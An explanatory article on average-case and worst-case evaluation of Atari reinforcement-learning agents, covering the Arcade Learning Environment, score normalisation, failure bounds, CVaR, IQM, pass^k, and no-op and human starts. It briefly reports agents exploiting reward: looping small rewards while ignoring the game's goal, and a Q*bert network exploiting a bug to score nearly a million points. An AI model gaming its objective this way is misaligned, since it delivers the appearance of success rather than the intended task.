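# Average-case and worst-case performance of game-playing reinforcement-learning agents, and what random starts and sticky actions reveal

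## How agents play and are scored on Atari games

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Games suit this method because their points can serve as the reward. For more than a decade, the standard test bed has been a suite of about sixty games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers rank agents by their average-case performance, which is the average number of points they score over many plays of these games. Worst-case performance is the lowest score in a stated set of plays or, more strictly, whether a particular failure occurs in any of them. An agent with an excellent average can still fail badly in some plays, and whether anyone notices depends a good deal on how researchers run the games and count the points.

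Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that part of Atari's appeal is that people outside the research field wrote the games for entertainment, so no experimenter could design them to favour a particular method. The games also differ enough that a trick for one seldom works in the rest.

### The loop of play

Agents connect to the games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). It is built on Stella, an emulator, meaning a program that reproduces the old console on a modern computer. The console had only a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, and a typical cartridge held 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. It drew a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 pixels high, sixty times a second. The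 joystick had three positions on each of two axes, plus one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. One of these, the "no-op", is to do nothing.

Breakout shows how the pieces fit together. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball knocks out earns points. Only four actions matter here: no-op, fire (which serves the ball), left and right. One turn of the loop goes like this:

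- The ALE gives the agent an observation, normally the picture on the screen. According to Farama's *Environments*, the current documentation of the software, a user can choose a greyscale picture or the 128 bytes of memory instead.
- The agent picks an action and sends it to the emulator.
- The emulator advances the game and returns the next picture, together with a reward and a signal for whether the game has ended.

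*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) defines the reward as the change in the game's score. In Breakout, the reward is zero at most steps and positive when the ball hits a brick. The paddle movement that made the hit possible came some time earlier, and in other games a reward can come thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Learning is hard in large part because the agent has to work out which earlier actions led to the reward.

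A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. Formally it assigns a probability to each action in each situation. An episode is one play of the game, from a reset to the end of the game or a time limit, and a trace is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. The score of an episode is the plain sum of its rewards:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

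where T is the number of steps the episode lasted.

Agents usually learn to maximise a slightly different quantity from the score they are evaluated on. Most training methods discount future rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its value, with γ a little below 1. Machado and colleagues note that agents trained this way generally get better undiscounted scores, and that discounting discourages them from delaying rewards. Many methods also clip rewards during training. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so that a single set of learning parameters would work across games with very different points scales. In Breakout, bricks in the upper rows are worth more than those in the lower rows, but clipping gives them all the same value during training.

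A high score also doesn't always mean that an agent is playing well. Machado and colleagues describe games in which an agent can score many points by endlessly repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a person would consider the goal.

### Frames, lives and the end of an episode

Agents rarely choose a new action on each of the 60 frames in a second. With frame skip, the agent chooses an action and the emulator repeats it for several frames, usually four, before the agent chooses again. A skip of four gives the agent 15 decisions a second. Running the emulator forward takes far less computation than running a neural network, so an agent that decides on every fourth frame can play nearly four times as many games in the same time. The skip length can also affect what the agent sees. Mnih and colleagues found that a skip of four made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible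 to the agent, so they used a skip of three for that game.

A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Frame stacking gives the agent the last few frames together so that it can detect motion. Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame, removed the colour, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked four of them, and most later agents use something similar. The stack still does not contain the complete state of the game, which includes anything the console keeps in memory but does not draw.

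Researchers have used two conventions for when an episode ends. Breakout gives the player five balls, or lives, and the game is over when the last one is gone. Some groups end a training episode at each lost life, expecting this to teach the agent to avoid dying, and then test it on whole games. Others end episodes only at game over. Machado and colleagues recommend using game over throughout, partly because the lives counter is game-specific information and partly because earlier work found that ending on a lost life can hurt performance. The choice also matters for studying failures, because an agent can lose a life in an episode that runs to game over and still finish with a high score.

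Some games could go on indefinitely, so researchers add a time limit. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) uses a common limit of 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. With a frame skip of four, the agent can make at most 27,000 decisions in that time.

### How an agent picks its action

Many of the best-known Atari agents learn action values. The value q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. After each step the learning algorithm moves the estimate towards a target,

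r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

which is the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value is greedy.

A purely greedy agent would never find out whether some other action is better, so during training agents usually play epsilon-greedily. The agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and takes the greedy action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues started with ε = 1, which is entirely random play, lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there. They then tested with ε = 0.05, which at 15 decisions a second is one random choice about every 1.3 seconds.

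Machado and colleagues report that epsilon-greedy policies, which make some moves at random, tend to score higher on Atari than greedy ones. Breakout shows one way this can happen. Farama notes that the game freezes at the start, and again after each lost life, until the player presses fire. If a greedy agent's network gives the highest value to "left" on the frozen screen, the agent keeps choosing "left" because the observation never changes, and it stays stuck until the time limit. With ε = 0.05 and four actions, each decision has a 1.25% chance of being a random press of fire, so play resumes after about five seconds on average.

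Seven learning agents account for most of the results on Atari that bear on average and worst cases:

- DQN (deep Q-network), from Mnih and colleagues, estimates action values with a neural network that takes in the screen. It trains on random samples from a memory of past steps, a technique with the name experience replay.
- A3C, which Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, runs many copies of the agent in parallel and learns a policy directly, alongside an estimate of how good each situation is.
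- Rainbow, from Hessel and colleagues, is DQN with six later improvements in one agent. One of them is to replay more often the steps from which there is more to learn.
- IQN, the subject of *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), learns the whole distribution of possible returns where DQN learns only the mean. A designer can therefore make it weigh bad outcomes more heavily, though the default setting is neutral towards risk.
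- Ape-X has many actors play at once and pour their experience into one shared replay memory, from which a single learner trains.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves a policy directly and limits how far any one update can change it.
- IMPALA also spreads play over many machines, and corrects for the fact that the actors' policies lag slightly behind the learner's.

Training runs are long. The usual budget of 200 million frames comes to about 38 days of play at the console's own speed.

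### Comparing scores across games

Points in one game mean nothing in another. A good score in Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, is around 30, while in Atlantis it is in the hundreds of thousands. To compare them, researchers rescale each score so that random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula:

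human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The appendix of *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists Space Invaders scores of 148.0 on average for random play, 1,668.7 for the human and 1,692.3 for DQN. DQN scores 1,544.3 points more than random play and the human scores 1,520.7 more, so DQN's normalised score is 1,544.3 divided by 1,520.7, or 101.6%. In Freeway, random play scores 0, so the normalised score is DQN's 30.8 divided by the human's 29.6, or 104%.

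The 100% mark depends heavily on which human sets it. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues reported that an expert player's median Space Invaders score was 3,690 after about two hours of practice. With that score in the formula, the same DQN result falls from 101.6% to about 44%. "Human-level" on Atari is therefore relative to a particular person's scores under particular conditions, and the scale is safer to use as a common unit than as a measure of skill.

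Researchers average an agent's scores over the episodes of each game, then combine the results for all the games into one headline number. Hessel and colleagues prefer the median across 57 games to the mean, because a few games with very high normalised scores dominate the mean. DQN's mean is 227.9%, for example, but its median is 79.1%. It scores 1,651% in Atlantis and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before the first reward.

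### Why the same actions give the same game

The Atari 2600 had no source of entropy, such as a physical process or clock, from which a game could draw unpredictable numbers. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers who wanted variety simulated randomness instead. They commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a row of bits that shifts one place at each step and fills the gap with a bit computed from the others. The output looks random but is determined entirely by the starting value, or seed, which had to be stored in the cartridge and so was the same every time.

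Programmers got around this by stepping the register once per frame, including while the title screen was showing. People take an unpredictable amount of time to start playing, and waiting half a second longer moves the register on by 30 steps, which changes the game that follows. Games that used pseudo-random numbers include Adventure, in which a bat steals and hides objects at random, and River Raid, which has unpredictable enemies. Other games relied on the player's actions for variety.

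None of this works on a software agent. The ALE resets the game to the same initial state each time, and the agent starts acting on the same frame, so the register holds the same value. In almost all the games the next state then depends only on the current state and the action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), with s₀ fixed

Applying the rule step by step produces the whole trace from the list of actions. Anyone who records the actions of one good episode can therefore play them back, without looking at the screen, and get exactly the same score. A fixed list like this is called an open-loop policy, as opposed to a closed-loop policy, which reacts to what it observes. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent could do well on Atari just by remembering sequences of actions, and some researchers have built agents that do this. Replay also has a legitimate use, because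 it lets a researcher reproduce a failure exactly from a list of at most a few tens of thousands of actions.

Averaging over episodes also adds no information when both the game and the agent are deterministic. A closed-loop policy with no randomness of its own always makes the same choice in the same situation, so from a fixed start it plays every episode identically, and its best, average and worst scores are the same. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with HNeat, a method that evolves neural networks by selection. HNeat's policies got the same score every time, so there was only one number to report. DQN, playing with ε = 0.05, averaged 168 points in Breakout and reached 225 in its best episode, and that spread came from the agent's own random moves. A deterministic agent's scores differ between episodes only if the evaluator adds randomness from outside, for instance by starting each episode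 with a random number of no-ops or by making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action.

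## What an average score says about the worst episode

When an evaluator adds randomness, an agent has a distribution of scores in a game instead of a single score. The evaluation protocol, meaning the fixed rules for starting, perturbing, ending and averaging test episodes, determines which episodes can occur and how often. Researchers usually publish the mean score. A rare collapse barely changes the mean, so a high average is weak evidence about the lowest scores.

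### Measures of average and worst performance

Let G be the score of one episode that an agent plays under a given protocol. Five quantities cover most of what people mean by average-case and worst-case performance:

- The expected score, E[G], is the average over all the episodes the protocol can produce, weighted by how likely each one is. This is average-case performance, and the mean of a batch of test episodes is an estimate of it.
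- The failure probability, p = P(the episode contains the failure), needs a definition of failure that the evaluator fixes in advance, such as "loses a life" or "scores below 500".
- The α-quantile, q_α, is the smallest score x for which P(G ≤ x) ≥ α. With α = 0.05 it is the 5th percentile.
- Conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the mean score of the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.1 it is the average of the worst tenth.
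- The minimum, min G(h) over all traces h in a set H, is worst-case performance in the strict sense. The yes-or-no version asks whether any trace in H contains the failure.

Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it measures the expected loss in the bad tail of an investment. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write it as

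CVaR_α = E[G | G ≤ q_α]

which works well when scores spread out smoothly. If many episodes tie at the quantile, the condition takes in all of them, and the result is an average over more than the fraction α. A version that avoids this problem averages the quantiles themselves:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du

The average score over the worst fraction α of episodes equals the ordinary mean when α = 1 and approaches the lowest score that can occur as α shrinks towards 0. The choice of α determines how much of the bad tail is included.

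Four of the five measures depend only on points, so only the failure probability (or the yes-or-no check over H) will reflect a lost life in a high-scoring episode.

### A worst case needs a set

Computing a worst case requires first specifying H, the set of games to consider. For a Breakout agent, H might contain the 30 games that begin after 1 to 30 no-ops, or every game that can arise when the emulator randomly repeats the agent's previous action. It might also contain every game an opponent could bring about, for instance by altering pixels on the screen. Adding games to a set can never raise its minimum score, so the same agent can have a worst case of 400 points over the starts and 0 points over the random repeats, and both figures can be correct.

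The minimum score over all possible noise includes episodes so unlikely that nobody will ever see them. For example, if the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 on each frame, the probability that it does so for 100 frames in a row, from a given frame onwards, is 0.25¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. For a deterministic agent, the minimum is the score it would get against an opponent who chose when to repeat actions and knew exactly which choices would hurt most. For this kind of noise, the failure probability and CVaR are usually more informative because they weight episodes by how often they happen. With 30 starts and no other randomness, the minimum is meaningful and takes little compute to find.

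Researchers who test other kinds of agents have to make the same choice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how dependably language-model agents carry out tasks such as processing refunds. They study natural variation and incidental faults but not adversarial attacks, so an agent that does well on their measures may still be easy to attack.

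### Two agents and thirty starts

Suppose two deterministic agents are tested under a protocol that has 30 equally likely starts and adds no other randomness. Agent A scores 1,000 from 29 of the starts and 0 from the other. Agent B scores 900 from all 30. A score below 500 counts as a failure.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 967 | 900 |
| Median | 1,000 | 900 |
| 5th percentile | 1,000 | 900 |
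| Mean of the worst three starts (CVaR at 10%) | 667 | 900 |
| Minimum | 0 | 900 |
| Failure probability | 3.3% | 0% |

A has the higher mean and the higher 5th percentile, which people often use as a stand-in for the worst case, but B does better on the worst three. The bad start makes up only 3.3% of episodes, so the 5th percentile lies just above it and is unaffected by how badly those episodes go. The same is true of any α-quantile when failures make up less than a fraction α of episodes.

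CVaR always includes the worst start, but which agent it favors depends on α. A's average over its worst k starts is 1,000 × (k − 1)/k, which reaches 900 at k = 10, so CVaR favors B when k is below 10 and A when k is above 10. The choice of formula also matters. A's 10% quantile is 1,000, so the conditional expectation of scores at or below that quantile would include all 30 starts and return 967.

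A is the better choice for a leaderboard, but B is better if a score of 0 stands for something that must not happen.

So far the evaluator has known all 30 scores. In practice, evaluators usually draw starts at random, and the same start can come up more than once. The chance that 30 such draws all miss A's bad start is

(29/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

So in 36% of evaluations A records 30 perfect scores, with a mean of 1,000 and no spread. With 100 draws, the chance of missing the bad start falls to 3.4%. Playing each start exactly once would always find it in 30 episodes, and an evaluator can likewise check every trace when the set is small enough to enumerate. The ranking by mean is very stable, though, because A's measured mean falls below 900 only if the bad start comes up at least four times in 30 draws, which happens in less than 2% of evaluations.

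### What a clean record proves

An evaluator who sees 30 episodes without a failure would like to know how common failures could still be. If the failure probability is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very surprising. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

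(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% after n = 30 clean episodes and 3.0% after n = 100. For larger n, it is close to 3/n. Lowering the bound to 1% therefore takes about 300 clean episodes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million, which is why researchers use search methods to look for very rare failures.

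Agent A's true failure probability of 3.3% is well below the 9.5% bound, so 30 episodes without a failure aren't enough to distinguish A from B.

The chance that all n episodes score above the 5th percentile of the agent's scores is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. An evaluator therefore needs at least 59 episodes to be 95% sure that the lowest score is at or below the 5th percentile.

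All of this assumes that the episodes are independent draws from one protocol, and that the evaluator decided what counts as a failure before seeing the results. For a deterministic agent with one fixed start, 100 clean episodes count as only one. The bound also applies only to the protocol that produced the episodes, so it does not cover starts or disturbances that the protocol never generates.

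Small samples are still common. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that take in images and text on 20 Atari games. Each model played ten 30-second runs of each game, with random action repeats switched off, and models were ranked by their average rank across games. Ten runs are enough for the benchmark's purpose, which was to separate strong players from weak ones on average. But if a particular failure never occurred in a model's ten runs of a game, the 95% upper bound on the chance of that failure per run would still be about 26%.

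### Variation between episodes and between training runs

A published Atari score usually averages over two sources of random variation. A trained agent does better in some episodes than in others, and rerunning the same training algorithm with a different random seed produces a different network, which may do better or worse in every episode. Someone who plans to use one particular trained agent mainly needs to know how much its score varies between episodes, while someone who plans to train a new agent also needs to know how much results vary between training runs.

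Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, kept the two apart. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games, ten times each, and had every trained agent play 100 games. The patterns they found differ a lot from game to game:

- In Breakout, the scores of the PPO agents covered nearly the whole range that is possible on the first level. The mean and standard error were 209.3 ± 3.2, which looks precise. The ±3.2 describes how well the researchers had pinned down the mean, and over 1,000 games it implies a standard deviation of about 100 points for a single game.
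- In Q\*bert, individual agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, had two separate clusters of scores. The mean of 2,425 fell between the clusters, among the scores the agents got least often.
- In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the ten agents, so the difference lay between training runs.

A single average can't distinguish these cases. Clary and colleagues also warn against picking the agent with the highest single score, since that favours agents with erratic scores over those with good ones. They recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores, which is practical because playing more test episodes takes far less computation than training more agents.

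The zero-failure bound also applies to training runs, with n as the number of runs, but it is much weaker there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) evaluates three trained agents 30 times each, which is typical of recent Atari work. If all 90 episodes in such a study were free of failures, the bound on each agent's failure probability per episode would be 9.5%. But the bound on the chance that a fourth training run produces an agent that fails at least once in 30 episodes would be 63%. Pooling the 90 episodes to get a bound of 3.3% would be a mistake, because episodes from one agent share any faults that came from its training.

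Uncertainty about the failure probability shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) counts a training seed as successful if the agent reaches the second phase of a task in most evaluation episodes. When all 50 seeds succeed, the 95% interval for the chance that a new seed will succeed is 92.9% to 100%. This allows a failure probability of up to 7.1%, slightly more than the 5.8% allowed by the one-sided bound above, because the interval is two-sided and uses a different approximation.

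Chan and colleagues separately measure how performance varies during a training run, between runs, and across episodes of one fixed policy. For each, they compute a spread (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and a risk (the CVaR). To get the risk across episodes, they freeze the network at the end of training, let it play, and divide the CVaR of its scores by the median score to reduce the effect of the scoring scale.

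They applied these measures to DQN and three of its descendants on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. On simulated robots, the two algorithms with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on both the spread and the risk of a fixed policy. These results are good evidence that the algorithms with the best typical scores are not always the most reliable.

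Chan and colleagues' results are less informative about how bad the worst Atari episodes were. They rank the algorithms within each game and then average the ranks, which hides whether an agent lost by a few points or by many. Each frozen policy also played for only 125,000 steps. At the usual limit of 27,000 decisions per episode, an agent that survives to the time limit completes fewer than five episodes in those steps, too few to estimate the tail of the score distribution.

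In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) studied how much training runs vary, using 100 runs for each algorithm and task, far more than usual. They argue that researchers often report the wrong statistic for this variation, a confidence interval for the mean, which narrows as the number of runs grows even though the spread of the runs stays the same. Standard deviation measures spread, but it can mislead when the scores form separate clusters. When PPO was trained to swing up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed and ended with scores near zero, outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

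An alternative measure is the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, divided by the range of possible or observed scores. On five Atari games, with random no-op starts and random action repeats, this width averaged 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow. The two agents varied by similar amounts, but Rainbow scored much higher. Its 5th percentile averaged 48.8%, while DQN's 95th percentile averaged 28.4%, so an unlucky Rainbow run generally beat a lucky DQN run.

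That is reassuring for anyone choosing between the two algorithms, but it has no bearing on the worst episode, because Tanaka and Mahmood score each run by its average over all training episodes. The range also excludes the worst 5% of runs by design. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends tolerance intervals, which widen the same kind of percentile range to allow for a small number of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood accept that tolerance intervals are more rigorous but prefer plain percentiles for being easier to read.

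### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

After averaging scores over episodes, researchers average over runs and games. The most influential advice on how to do this comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which addresses the noise in these averages. Training five agents on each of 50 or more Atari games takes over 1,000 days of GPU time, so most papers rely on three to ten runs per game. With so few runs, many apparent improvements of one algorithm over another could be luck.

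"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, or IQM. Its main case study uses Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents only two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. The score of one run in one game is already the mean of 100 test episodes. Ten runs per game give 260 human-normalised scores. To get the IQM, a researcher pools and sorts all 260, discards the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and takes the mean of the remaining 130.

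Outlier games dominate the ordinary mean, as Hessel and colleagues had pointed out. In the game James Bond, two of the agents in the study scored more than 50 times the human reference. Such outliers don't affect the median, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it, and it varies a lot between sets of runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) averages the middle half of the scores and gives much narrower confidence intervals than the median. When Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised one algorithm's scores by a fixed percentage, they could detect the change with far fewer runs by using the IQM.

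The number of runs needed for reliable intervals is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues found that their method, which resamples the runs within each game, gave good intervals for the IQM with as few as ten runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that resampled intervals needed 10, 50 or 100 runs to become usable, depending on how the researcher weighted algorithms and games.

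The IQM is a sensible choice for comparing algorithms on a small budget, but it is close to the worst choice for studying failures because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. In the example with 260 scores, an algorithm could score zero in all ten runs of six games, and all 60 zeros would be among the 65 lowest scores that the IQM discards. Raising them to just below the cut-off would not change the result. Each score is also already an average of 100 episodes, so an agent that scores 1,000 in 97 test episodes and 0 in three enters the calculation as a run with a score of 970.

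Means and medians across games can also hide failure on whole games. *Agent57* (2020) compares an agent of the same name with MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game. MuZero has the highest mean and median human-normalised scores over 57 games, but its 5th percentile across games is 0.03%, against 116.67% for Agent57. With 57 games, the 5th percentile is close to the third-lowest score, so MuZero played about three games no better than random. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) also reports the 5th percentile, for much the same reason.

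Agarwal and colleagues were aware that any single number leaves things out, and they recommend publishing a performance profile alongside it. For N runs on each of M games, the profile is the curve

F(z) = (number of the M × N runs with a score above z) / (M × N)

If F(0.5) = 0.8, then 80% of runs scored above half the human reference. The left end of the curve shows the low scores that the IQM drops. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 0.5, and if no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve.

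The performance profiles of two algorithms often cross, which means that each does better over a different range of scores. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN appeared better than Rainbow at thresholds of twice the human score and above, and worse below that. Chan and colleagues found IQN more reliable on many measures, which is compatible with this result. Their measures capture how much an algorithm's performance varies within each game, while the low end of the profile mostly reflects the games an algorithm never learned to play well.

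Two summary numbers measure performance at that low end. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, usually the human score, with scores above the target counting as no shortfall. Agarwal and colleagues found that some recent algorithms had better averages than older ones but did worse on games where they were below human level. They also suggest in their appendix taking the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, which is CVaR at α = 0.25 and covers the bottom quarter that the IQM leaves out.

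The smallest unit in a standard profile is still a run average, so the profile shows bad runs and bad games but hides bad episodes. Agarwal and colleagues mention a simple fix in passing, which is to build the profile from the scores of individual episodes. Agent A's curve from the example would then start at 0.967, making the missing 3.3% visible.

### Passing on every trial

Researchers who test language-model agents have faced the same problem and addressed it more directly. Their tasks, such as changing a customer's order, usually end in success or failure, so there is no score to average within a trial. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, instead gives the chance of at least one success in k trials.

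If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the unbiased estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With eight successes in ten trials and k = 3, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%, while pass@3 is 100%, because any three trials must include at least one success. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so they describe an agent's best and worst sides.

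Agent A's pass^30 can also be calculated. If each trial begins from a random start, it is (29/30)³⁰, or 36%. This equals the chance that an evaluator misses A's bad start, because an agent passes every trial exactly when the evaluator sees no failure.

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was only about 25%. If the agent had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The higher figure means that the agent almost always solved some tasks and often failed others, which the 61% average does not show.

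Newer models show the same divergence. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each of a large set of office and dialogue tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs, at 70.4%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 82.9% on pass@3, the share passed in at least one run, but Sonnet's pass^3 was 67.8% and Gemini's was 57.8%. The researchers then made the simulated services fail at random, with error rates of up to 60%. Pass@3 barely changed, while pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

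With small k, pass^k reveals inconsistency much more clearly than it reveals rare failures. Agent A would have a pass^3 of 90%, and an agent that fails once in a thousand trials would have 99.7%. Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, one task that an agent always fails has little effect on the score when there are hundreds of others.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score is still an average, though. It equals one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, so an agent with a 1% chance of a violation of the highest severity would score 0.99 out of 1. For this reason they treat any drop in the safety measures, however small, as a breach of a hard constraint.

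## Random starting states: no-op starts and human starts

The least intrusive way to add randomness to an Atari game is to vary only where each test episode begins. In a no-op start, the agent takes over after a random number of idle actions, while in a human start, it takes over partway through a person's game. Both protocols use a short list of starting states, so an evaluator can compute a deterministic agent's exact worst case.

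### What the idle actions do

A no-op start has four steps:

1. The ALE resets the game to its usual initial state.
2. The evaluator draws a whole number k at random, usually between 0 and 30.
3. The emulator runs k no-ops, whatever the agent would have preferred.
4. The agent takes control and plays to the end of the game or the time limit, with no further randomness from the protocol.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, point out that no-ops move the game on, so that enemies and other objects are in slightly different places when the agent takes over. No-ops can also reseed the game's pseudo-random numbers, because some games step their generator once per frame. Thirty no-ops last half a second, or two seconds if the emulator holds each one for four frames. The opening position changes very little in that time, but if the generator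 has been reseeded, everything that follows can be different. The limit of 30 is a convention, and Hausknecht and Stone tried up to 499 no-ops.

### About thirty traces

Let s₀ be the reset state and sₖ the state after k no-ops, so that

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, no-op)

From each sₖ, a deterministic agent produces exactly one trace, hₖ. Its worst case under the protocol is

min { G(h₀), G(h₁), …, G(h₃₀) }

which an evaluator can find by playing each start once. Counting from 0 to 30 gives 31 starts. Giacobbe and colleagues count from 0 to 29, which gives 30, and they ran agents from all of them to check safety properties. At the usual limit of 108,000 frames per episode, 30 starts take at most 3.24 million frames, less than 2% of a normal training budget. The mean, the minimum and the failure probability all come out exact, with no need for confidence intervals. Thirty random draws, by contrast, cover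 only about 19 of the 30 starts on average, and 100 draws cover about 29.

The exact calculation requires the emulator, Stella, to begin in the same state every time. Stella fills the console's memory with random values at startup, using a seed from the computer's clock, so the evaluator has to use a fixed seed instead.

The agent also has to be deterministic, which rules out epsilon-greedy testing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested agents with no-op starts and ε = 0.05 for five minutes of play per episode, so about 225 of the 4,500 decisions in each episode were random. Each start then branches into far more traces than anyone could run, and the evaluator has to estimate from samples again. Rainbow causes the same difficulty because it explores by adding random noise to its network's weights. Switching off the agent's randomness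 makes the calculation possible again, but the result then describes a slightly different agent, which may get stuck on Breakout's frozen opening screen.

### A million points from some starts

Q\*bert gives the clearest example of how much the start can matter. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. Each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and has each copy play one game. A weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies becomes the network for the next round.

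One of the resulting Q\*bert networks found a bug in the game. It completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happens.

The network was tested in 30 episodes, each starting with a random number of no-ops, up to 30. It always chose the action with the highest output, so differences between episodes came from the starts. In 22 of the 30 episodes, it failed to trigger the bug and got a low score. The published mean score is 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050.

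No episode's score can have been anywhere near that mean. Eight scores of about 970,000 and 22 of about 6,000 would reproduce both the mean and the standard deviation almost exactly. With van Hasselt and colleagues' reference scores for Q\*bert, the mean corresponds to a human-normalised score of 1,979%, and a score of 6,000 to 44%. The network therefore probably played at less than half the human level in nearly three-quarters of its episodes.

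A second network from the same algorithm averaged 16,673 with a standard deviation of 6. Its mean is about a sixteenth of the first network's, but it would have outscored that network from most starts, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs a dependable Q\*bert player.

The first network's failure probability is also quite uncertain, because 22 failures in 30 randomly drawn episodes give a 95% interval of about 54% to 88%.

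The training method may have encouraged this kind of unreliability. Each copy plays only one game per round, so a copy that fails from most starting states can still rank first if it happens to get a favorable one.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found large differences between starts in other games too. Their best Breakout network averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, and from some starts it lost quickly with only a few points. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one network averaged 0.3 after the shorter of two training periods, with a standard deviation of 20.7, almost the largest possible. It must have won about half of its games by nearly 21 points and lost the rest by nearly as much, depending only on how long the game had idled before the network took over.

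Other networks showed no variation. The study lists twelve results for Q\*bert, from three runs of each combination of two algorithms and two training times. In nine of them, all 30 episodes had the same score. So even in the same game, a test with random starts can reveal a lot about one network and add nothing for another.

Half a second of idling can make the difference between a network's best and worst play. These networks were trained with evolution strategies, so the results do not show how often DQN or Rainbow would collapse from particular starts.

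### Starting from a person's game

No-op starts are a weak test of how an agent handles unfamiliar situations, partly because the agent has often trained with them. Hessel and colleagues, for example, used up to 30 no-ops in both training and testing. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced human starts in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) to measure how well agents generalise to states they may never have encountered in training.

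Human starts are 100 states per game, sampled from a professional's play. The emulator can reach each state by replaying the professional's actions up to that moment. The agent then takes control and plays until the game ends or until 108,000 frames have passed, including the frames the professional played. The agent's result is its average score over the 100 starts, counting only the points it earns itself.

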